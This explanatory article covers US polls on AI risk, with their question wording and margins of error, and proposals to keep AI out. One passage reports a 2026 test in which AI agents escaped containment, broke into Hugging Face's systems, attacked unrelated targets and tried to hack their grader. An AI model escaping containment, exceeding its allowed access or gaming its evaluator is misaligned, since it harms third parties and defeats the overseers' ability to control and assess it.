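# Public Attitudes Toward AI Risk and Proposals to Separate Societies from AI Development

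## Background: what the polls ask about and what keeping AI out can mean

Pollsters now regularly ask whether people fear artificial intelligence (AI), and some towns, schools, religious communities and legislators have begun to write rules that keep parts of it out. Fear of AI and support for keeping it out do not always go together. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop it altogether. People who fight a data center, a building full of computers that train and run AI systems, may object more to the noise than to anything the computers do.

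### Systems, agents and superintelligence

An AI system is software that does work that would otherwise require human judgment, such as answering a question or writing a computer program. Most of the systems in the news are built on large language models. Developers make such a model by running a very large amount of text through a network of numbers and adjusting them until the network predicts the text well. Further training teaches it to answer questions and complete tasks. Developers do not write the model's behavior line by line, so they find out what it will do largely by testing it, and they cannot remove unwanted behavior the way a programmer fixes a faulty line of code.

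An AI agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. It repeatedly takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, perhaps for hours, without a person approving each one. Many agents can run on the same model at once.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Laws and polls define the word differently. Around the start of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill against "superintelligent" AI. Common Dreams reported that they use the term for programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down. Under that definition, an AI smarter than every living person might well be legal if its owners could always switch it off, but people who tell pollsters that superintelligence should be illegal may not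 intend that exception.

### Three different fears

The question "Are you worried about AI?" can refer to at least three kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, such as a criminal using a model to help break into a bank. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it or shut it down, which can happen even if nobody intended harm. Social harm can occur without either of these, as when employers buy AI systems that work as promised and people lose their jobs.

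Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists all three together in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Politicians also group these risks together. Common Dreams reported that William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, warned of an escaped bioweapon, authoritarians who use AI to entrench their power, and a rogue AI hacker that takes down the economy, though only the last involves losing control of AI.

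Extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, is a degree of harm that could have more than one cause. A person could use AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system that nobody can stop could kill everyone, but job loss is unlikely to cause extinction. Readers therefore can't tell from a high number on an extinction question which cause respondents have in mind, and they can tell even less from a high number on a question about "harm". The Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* concerned "serious harm to society", which respondents could take to mean misuse, loss of control or job loss. CBS News asked separately about AI acting on its own and people using AI against others, and respondents worried more about the second.

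The distinction also matters for remedies. Keeping chatbots out of a school may help children learn to write, but it does not protect them from an AI system that escapes from a laboratory in another state.

### What the public has heard, 2022 to 2026

For most people, the story starts in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that anyone could try and that answered questions in ordinary language. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that listed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google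 DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and development continued. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had little to study during it.

The public got a concrete example of AI risk on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a notice about a security incident during a test of its models. Agents had escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, counts two models, while Amodei describes a swarm of agents. Both can be right, because one model can run as many agents. Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to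 their task and tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance.

A month later, OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had meanwhile made a similar announcement about its own models, roughly a week apart from OpenAI's, and that both companies paused some of their tests.

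The break-in fits the first half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against their operator's wishes and OpenAI did not know at first. It did not show a system that its makers could never again shut down. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about a more skilled swarm with the same disposition, which he forecasts could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within six to twelve months.

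In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. The "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. *Pacing the Frontier* requests government support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It argues that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is a smaller request than the one Gold reported for CNN, which was that the US government slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, could therefore sign the statement without calling for OpenAI to stop any of its work immediately.

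On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views, though a view doesn't mean that someone read the post, and not all the viewers were Americans. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend), publicly agreed that the danger was real. He also said that the risk from present models was low, a remark that Common Dreams reported but that got less attention.

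Amodei's essay followed that weekend. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but objected to the proposal coming from Amodei, whose company was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thought the real issue was whether the industry should police itself.

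The Pew Research Center conducted its survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, before any of this summer's news (Faverio, Park and McClain 2026, *Methodology*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its interviews on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's notice. CBS News and YouGov interviewed from 16 to 18 September. The Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on 20 September, and 69 percent of its respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. If worry looks higher in September than in February, the reason may be the break-in, Coxon or a different question. Some of the rise may also fade.

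### How a poll works

A national poll in the United States uses answers from a thousand or so people to estimate what more than 260 million adults think. The estimate is most reliable with a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The polling company Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel this way. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ipsos KnowledgePanel® and 5K Omnibus Methodology* (2026), Ipsos at first dialed random telephone numbers, then switched in 2009 to the Postal Service's list of addresses as more households gave up their landlines. People cannot volunteer for such a panel, but they can decline to join it or to answer a particular survey. Of the 5,854 panel members whom the Pew Research Center approached in February 2026, 5,119 (87 percent) answered, but that figure leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel.

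An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers whose answers the pollster weights to resemble the population. YouGov's is one. Such panels are cheaper and faster than probability-based panels. Pollsters call both kinds "nationally representative", so that phrase doesn't show which kind a poll used, but "probability-based" does. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* describes the Reuters poll of August 2025 as probability-based. Ipsos (2026) used the same panel for Reuters in May 2026, so the September poll very likely used it too. For one international survey, Ipsos (2025) interviewed Americans through KnowledgePanel and people abroad through online panels and "river sampling", which recruits respondents while they are browsing other websites. Differences between countries in such a survey could partly result from the different methods.

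Weighting adjusts a sample whose makeup differs from the population's. Suppose that 40 percent of adults hold a degree but 50 percent of respondents do. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. If 30 percent of the graduates and 50 percent of the others are worried about AI, the raw result is 40 percent and the weighted result is 42 percent. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists the traits used to weight that poll: age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote. Comfort with technology isn't among them. If people who enjoy filling in online surveys also view AI more favorably than others of the same age and education, these weights will not remove the difference. This is a problem for polls about AI, and it is likely to be greatest in polls where respondents sign themselves up.

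Even a perfect random draw misses the true figure by some amount, because a different draw would have picked different people. The margin of error puts a size on this:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the fraction who gave a certain answer. The square root is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share, and about 95 percent of random samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had 1,277 respondents. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, where p(1−p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,277 gives about 0.000196, taking the square root gives 0.0140, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.027, or about 2.7 percentage points. Reuters gave the margin as 3 points. For an answer that only 10 percent of respondents chose, the margin is about 1.6 points. To halve a margin, a pollster needs four times as many respondents.

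Published margins of error are often wider than the formula's, because weighting makes some respondents count more than others, which reduces the sample's precision. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had 1,320 respondents, for whom the formula gives a margin of 2.7 points, but it reports 3.48. It also reports a "design effect" of 1.67, meaning its weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives approximately the published margin.

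Results for subgroups are even less certain. The May Ipsos poll had a margin of error of 2.8 points overall, 5.0 for Republicans and 5.5 for Democrats, so a five-point gap between the parties could easily be chance. Comparing two polls also combines their errors. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is nearly 4 points for two samples of about 1,277 people. The Straits Times reported that the share of Americans who see AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36 percent in August to a record 39 percent in September. The share may have risen, but a three-point change between two polls of that size is weak evidence that it did.

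The margin of error doesn't account for a badly worded question. It also doesn't strictly apply to opt-in panels, where nobody knows each person's chance of being selected. Pollsters report a margin for those polls anyway, assuming that weighting has made the volunteers resemble a random sample.

### Four ways to keep AI out

People who want to keep AI out have proposed or tried four kinds of restriction, which differ in what they forbid and who must obey them.

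| Barrier | What the rule forbids | Who has to obey | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site ban | AI infrastructure, chiefly data centers, in a place | Anyone who wants to build there | A town council refuses all new data centers |
| System ban | Building or supplying a kind of AI | Developers | The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw superintelligent programs |
| Use ban | AI in a particular task or institution | The people who do that task | A state forbids parole boards to let software decide who goes free |
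| Communal abstention | Use of AI by a community's own members, wholly or in part | The members | A congregation agrees to do without chatbots |

Any of the four can be permanent or a moratorium, meaning a ban that lasts for a set period or until a stated condition is met. A proposal can also combine several. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a moratorium on "advanced" AI development, which would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Lawrence, the Michigan candidate, wants to pause both model development and data center construction, which combines a system ban with a site ban.

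The barriers in the table all differ from containment, which means keeping an AI system locked in. OpenAI's test environment was an attempt at containment, and it failed in July 2026. With every barrier except the system ban, a group of people tries to keep an AI system, its machinery or its decisions away from themselves, while the system exists or may come to exist somewhere. The system ban aims to prevent the system from existing at all, at least wherever the law applies.

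Ordinary safety regulation, by contrast, lets companies build and sell AI under certain conditions, such as testing it before release or reporting accidents. Several American states have laws of this type for frontier models. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three of these laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are probably the only mechanism that can prevent a catastrophe.

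Pacing AI development is close to the border between regulation and a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law with five elements. Risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators are plainly regulation, and slowing the frontier's general pace mostly is too. But he also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a rule that forbids developers to let AI build its successors unchecked is hard to distinguish from a ban on that one activity.

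## How many people think AI could end human life

Support for restrictions on AI depends partly on how much danger people see. Three national polls in September and October 2026 put the share of Americans who see a danger that AI could end human life at 73, 63 and 33 percent. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 40 points within a few weeks, and most of the gap comes from what the pollsters asked and which answers they added together.

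### Three polls and their answer scales

The highest figure, 73 percent, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026. That is the share who were very or somewhat concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival".

The London firm Public First carried out Politico's poll online from 13 to 15 September among 2,064 adults, according to TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). The poll asked people to rate the risk rather than their concern about it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* quotes the top three ratings as "moderate risk", "significant risk" and "almost certain". Politico added these three together and reported that 63 percent "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted by Common Dreams. Someone who chose "moderate risk" might not have described their view that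 way.

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH, says 33 percent of adults saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The figure comes from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October through Ipsos' probability-based KnowledgePanel. Some questions went to only half the sample, about 1,270 people, and this may have been one of them. The 33 percent may also combine "high" and "very high" answers, since *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the same poll by iDNES.cz, refers to "high or very high" risk for a neighboring question about jobs.

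| Poll | What people rated | Answers, in percent | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, from Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38, somewhat 35, not so 14, not at all 11 | 73 (top two answers) |
| Politico, from Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17, significant 20, moderate 26, very low 15, none 7, don't know 15 | 63 (top three answers) |
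| ABC/Post/Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High 33 | 33 |

The three polls differ much less if one counts only the strongest answers. Quinnipiac found 38 percent very concerned, and 37 percent of Politico's respondents chose "significant" or "almost certain". Both figures are within five points of ABC's 33 percent.

The ten-point gap between the Quinnipiac and Politico polls also nearly disappears when people without an opinion are excluded. In the Politico poll, 85 percent of respondents gave an opinion and 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, which is 74 percent of those with an opinion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 98 percent gave an opinion and 73 percent were concerned, which is also 74 percent.

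Some of this agreement is luck. Without the don't-knows, the share giving the strongest answers rises to 44 percent in Politico's poll and 39 percent in Quinnipiac's, which still leaves them up to 11 points from ABC's figure. That gap is much less puzzling than one of 40 points. Some alarm may have faded by October. ABC also asked about extinction alongside hacking, job loss and other risks, and people who have just called hacking a high risk may want a milder word for something they consider less likely.

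### Belief, worry, ranking and preference

An answer to one of these questions may reflect how likely the person thinks AI is to kill everyone, how much that possibility worries them, where they rank AI among other problems, or whether they want a government or company to act.

People can easily hold one of these without the others:

- A woman of eighty thinks AI will probably finish humanity off in a century or two, and it doesn't bother her much.
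- A father puts the chance at one in a thousand and lies awake anyway, because his children would be among the dead.
- A translator who has lost her clients to software calls AI the country's biggest problem and considers extinction a plot for films.
- A man who lives beside a noisy data center wants AI development stopped and has never thought about extinction at all.

A respondent can take "How concerned are you about the possibility?" to mean either "How likely is it?" or "How bad would it be?" Someone who reads it the second way could reasonably answer "very concerned" even if they think the outcome is very unlikely.

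The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. 25 percent thought extinction likely and did not list AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So roughly 7 percent of the people who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Since the published figures are rounded, that is hardly a difference.

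Voters who didn't choose AI may still care about it. Each could choose only two issues, and someone frightened of AI might still choose food prices and medical costs. Polls that let people rate each problem separately find much more concern about AI. In a March 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) found that 66 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, though 86 percent were that concerned about inflation.

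People's policy preferences don't follow from their beliefs about the risk either. In Politico's poll, 48 percent favored pausing AI development, but only 37 percent saw a significant risk or worse. So at least 11 percent favored a pause even though they saw a moderate risk or less, or had no opinion on the risk. At least 15 percent saw a moderate risk or worse but did not favor a pause. Many of them may reason like the respondents to a CBS News poll. Most of those respondents worried that AI would harm people on its own, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

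### How the question shapes the answer

Since 2023 YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". People choose from four degrees of concern, much as they do in Quinnipiac's poll, but "will cause the end" is a much stronger phrase than "could potentially threaten", because something can threaten human survival without ending it. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned in September 2026. Even the figure for liberals was 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country. The polls also differ in their samples and dates, but the wording probably explains a good part of the gap.

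In March 2026 YouGov asked a nearly identical question with "a technology" in place of "AI", and 41 percent were concerned while 45 percent were not. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should be at least as afraid that some technology will, since AI is a technology and so are nuclear weapons. Yet 41 percent is slightly less than the 43 percent whom YouGov found concerned about AI in late 2023. The polls were more than two years apart, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if people respond to the image a word brings to mind rather than estimate a probability.

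Results also depend on which answers a survey offers. A scale with only degrees of concern has no option for people who are mainly cautious. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose any number of feelings about advances in AI, 54 percent chose "cautious" and 47 percent chose "concerned".

Some respondents agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, out of politeness or to finish the survey faster. This tendency, called acquiescence, inflates agreement with statements that people can only accept or reject. Reuters and Ipsos used this format in a May 2023 poll of more than 4,400 adults. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* reports that 61 percent agreed that AI poses risks to humanity and 22 percent disagreed. Acquiescence may explain some of the 18-point gap between that 61 percent and YouGov's 43 percent six months later. But the two polls also covered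 different subjects. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) describes the 61 percent as believing that AI could threaten civilization, which could collapse without humans going extinct.

Survey respondents do not always agree with statements that sound agreeable. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed the following year, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). People also do not express the same alarm about every threat. YouGov found that 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them, while the two groups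 were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70 and 69 percent).

Many people have no settled opinion on human extinction until a pollster asks, and then they form one from whatever comes to mind. In Politico's poll, 15 percent said they didn't know. Two weeks later, only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Some of those who told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned" would probably have chosen "don't know" if offered it.

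The preceding questions also affect what comes to mind. Somebody who has just answered three questions about runaway AI agents will find it easier to imagine the end of humanity than somebody who was asked about homework. The order of the answers can matter too, since people who read quickly may pick an early one. In its regular question on AI in daily life, Pew Research Center (2026) shows "more excited than concerned" first to some respondents and "more concerned than excited" first to others, which spreads careless answers over both sides.

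Advocacy groups can honestly get a large number by asking a question to which few people would say no. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress had a polling firm ask 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63 percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. A person can say yes to this question and still think extinction is impossible. The figure happens to match Politico's 63 percent, so readers could easily think the two results confirm each other.

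A sponsor's views can also affect how it describes its results. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, writes that adults who know more about AI "readily recognize the risks of advanced AI". By writing "recognize", the institute assumes that these risks exist, which its critics dispute. Still, people who know more about AI may be more concerned about it. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* covers a survey from late 2024 with YouGov's wording, in which 36 percent of all respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

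These comparisons can't isolate the effect of wording, because the pollster, the date and the sample changed along with the words. To do that, a pollster has to split one sample at random, give each part a different version of the question and compare the answers. Such tests are rare in polling on AI risk. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tests whether the views of 1,007 likely voters change with the wording, but it asks about regulation rather than extinction, and the institute is an advocacy group. Any estimate of how much of the gap in extinction polls comes from wording is therefore an informed guess.

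### Asking for a number

Asking for a numerical probability removes some of the vagueness of labels such as "moderate risk" and "very low", which people may interpret differently. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard how probable it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This question is broader than the ones in the national polls because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. The audience chose among seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range.

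Kestin and Soares adapted the question from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked about extinction in several different ways. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version could write in any number. Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

The tenfold difference between the medians is weak evidence on whether laypeople are more afraid than experts. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares had also added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out government intervention. The researchers had answered more than two years earlier, when AI was less advanced.

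The event is more informative about how firmly people hold such numbers. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. The median rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, which is the smallest increase a median in bands can show. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

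Newcomers were the most likely to change their minds. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers' initial estimates were not clearly different from everyone else's, so they seem to have held them less firmly. This fits the idea that many people form an opinion when asked for one. However, the study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an hour of warnings may feel some pressure to sound worried. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote both the book and the study.

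Before the talk, 57 percent of the same audience put the risk at 40 percent or higher, and 93 percent agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. At least 36 percent therefore supported making this a priority while putting the risk below 40 percent.

A numerical estimate also shows how the same belief could lead to different answers in different polls. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a more than 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade, according to The Straits Times. A respondent who put the chance at 12 percent could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. She could also tell ABC that the risk was high, since most people would consider a 12 percent chance of a plane crash too high to fly. For Politico, she might pick "moderate" or "significant". But if The Argument's pollsters asked whether extinction was likely, she would have to say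 no. Someone who agreed with the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent would have more trouble with Politico's scale, which has no option between "very low" and "moderate".

Different time frames make the figures even harder to compare. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Politico used the phrase "one day". In a YouGov poll, 51 percent of Americans said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years from any cause, so someone with no particular fear of AI might still think there is a moderate chance that AI will be the cause at some point.

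### The same question since 2023

Pollsters who repeat a question in the same words can show how answers change over time, regardless of what the question measures. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few on extinction that go back to 2023.

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) records the answers of 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023. Assuming the answers are listed in YouGov's usual order, 18 percent were very concerned and 25 percent somewhat concerned, for a total of 43 percent. A year later, the survey that MarketingProfs covered put the figure at 36 percent. Sampling error alone would not easily produce a drop that large, but the second survey also asked about jobs and the economy, which may have affected the answers. In 2025, YouGov reported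 that concern had risen again since March of that year. Concern about extinction therefore did not rise steadily as the models improved.

The clearest change by September 2026 was in how concern differed by political leaning. In 2023, 45 percent of conservatives and 42 percent of liberals were concerned. Since then, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives. Other polls, which asked different questions, suggest a similar shift. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70 percent of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 were worried about the threat to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Joe Biden's voters. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. Politico's poll shows a narrower divide. Among both Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 17 percent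 thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. The main difference was that 26 percent of Harris's voters called the risk "significant", compared with 17 percent of Trump's.

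## Which harms people fear most, and who is most worried

Extinction ranked last, at 33 percent, among the dangers that people rated in the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. The Pulse of NH reports the share of adults who saw a high risk of each of the others: AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent), AI eliminating many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 percent), and greater economic inequality (54 percent).

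None of these is quite the same as loss of control. "AI hacking secure computer systems" could mean criminals misusing AI or AI agents acting alone, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The fear of losing the ability to decide without AI is about dependence, where AI does what its users ask and they forget how to manage without it. So the 62 percent doesn't show that most Americans expect AI to escape its operators.

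### Job loss comes second on every list

Which harm ranks first depends heavily on which harms the pollster lists. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) found that voters in April thought AI did the most damage to privacy, with 63 percent saying it hurts and 13 percent saying it helps. Job creation in the United States came next, at 56 to 21 percent. Privacy isn't among the risks in ABC's published results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, the top worry was political chaos, at 77 percent. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) lists permanent job loss next (71 percent), followed by people giving up human relationships for AI companions (two-thirds) and AI's electricity use (61 percent).

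Job loss is the only harm that appears in all three sets of results. It ranked second each time, behind a different harm in each, so it is the most consistent fear, though not necessarily the greatest.

The order changes again when people are asked what the government should do about AI. In an October 2026 poll by AP and the research center NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could rate both as important, so these similar results are weak evidence of which fear is stronger. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his first concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and also mentioned *The Terminator*.

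### People using AI, or AI acting alone

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent had no opinion.

A forced-choice question shows which danger people fear more, but not how much they fear each one. Someone who picks misuse may be almost as afraid of AI agents. But misuse also drew more concern when CBS News asked about the two dangers separately, so the question format probably doesn't explain the order.

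Misuse is easier to imagine because it involves only a familiar enemy using a new tool. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) covers a Gallup survey in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43 percent who thought it very likely.

To fear autonomous AI, people must also believe that AI can act on its own, and many don't. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. About 42 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems (the kind that produce text or images) "can only do what humans tell them to do". A third disagreed, and the rest took neither side. People who believe AI only follows instructions have good reason to fear criminals and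 hostile governments but little reason to fear runaway agents. The survey took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, so this belief may be less common now.

Real incidents don't always fit one side of Quinnipiac's question. OpenAI's agents chose their own targets, but people at OpenAI had set up the test and missed the warning signs, so a respondent who blames the company could reasonably answer "humans".

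### Bad for the country, less bad for me

People tend to expect AI to do more damage to society than to themselves. In the ABC poll, 57 percent called it bad for society and 49 percent called it bad for them personally. The gap was wider in the survey by Eom and colleagues, where 49 percent chose one of the top two risk levels for society, 35 percent for the average American and 24 percent for themselves.

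Jobs follow the same pattern. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Some of this may be wishful thinking, but both answers can be right, because losing one job in ten to AI would be a disaster for the country even though most workers would keep their jobs.

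More people report a personal worry about job loss when the question includes others in their household. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53 percent of respondents in June worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. That figure can include a retired woman worried about the delivery job of a son who lives with her, whereas Quinnipiac's would exclude her.

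### Has general concern grown?

The longest American series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned as 37 percent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026. Almost all of the rise took place between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT came out. The small changes since then could be chance, as the latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 percent over the five years.

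Quinnipiac's series is shorter and shows larger changes. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected more good fell by only 4 points, while the share without an opinion fell by 7. So more of the increase seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion than from people who had expected more good.

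By the end of September the figure was 53 percent. The break-in, Coxon's resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown all happened between the last two polls, but none of them visibly changed the answers to this question. This isn't very surprising, since people thinking about their day-to-day lives probably have in mind their jobs, their phones and their children's homework rather than such events.

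Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys conducted with Bentley University, describes a third pattern, in which the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent by 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent after two years of gradual improvement. Gallup's harm figure is lower than Quinnipiac's largely because Gallup offers "equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer, which 52 percent chose.

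Pew's figure may have stayed flat while the other two rose because its answer categories don't measure increases in concern among people who were already more concerned than excited in 2025. But the share of people expecting AI to reduce jobs rose in all three pollsters' surveys, from 64 to 71 percent in Pew's between 2024 and 2026, from 56 to 70 percent in Quinnipiac's between April 2025 and March 2026, and from 73 to 79 percent in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026.

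### Young adults

Pew's flat national figure also hides two large movements in opposite directions. These are the percentages in each age group who were more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

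Since 2024, concern has risen by 16 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64. The youngest group used to be the least worried by a wide margin and is now about as worried as the oldest.

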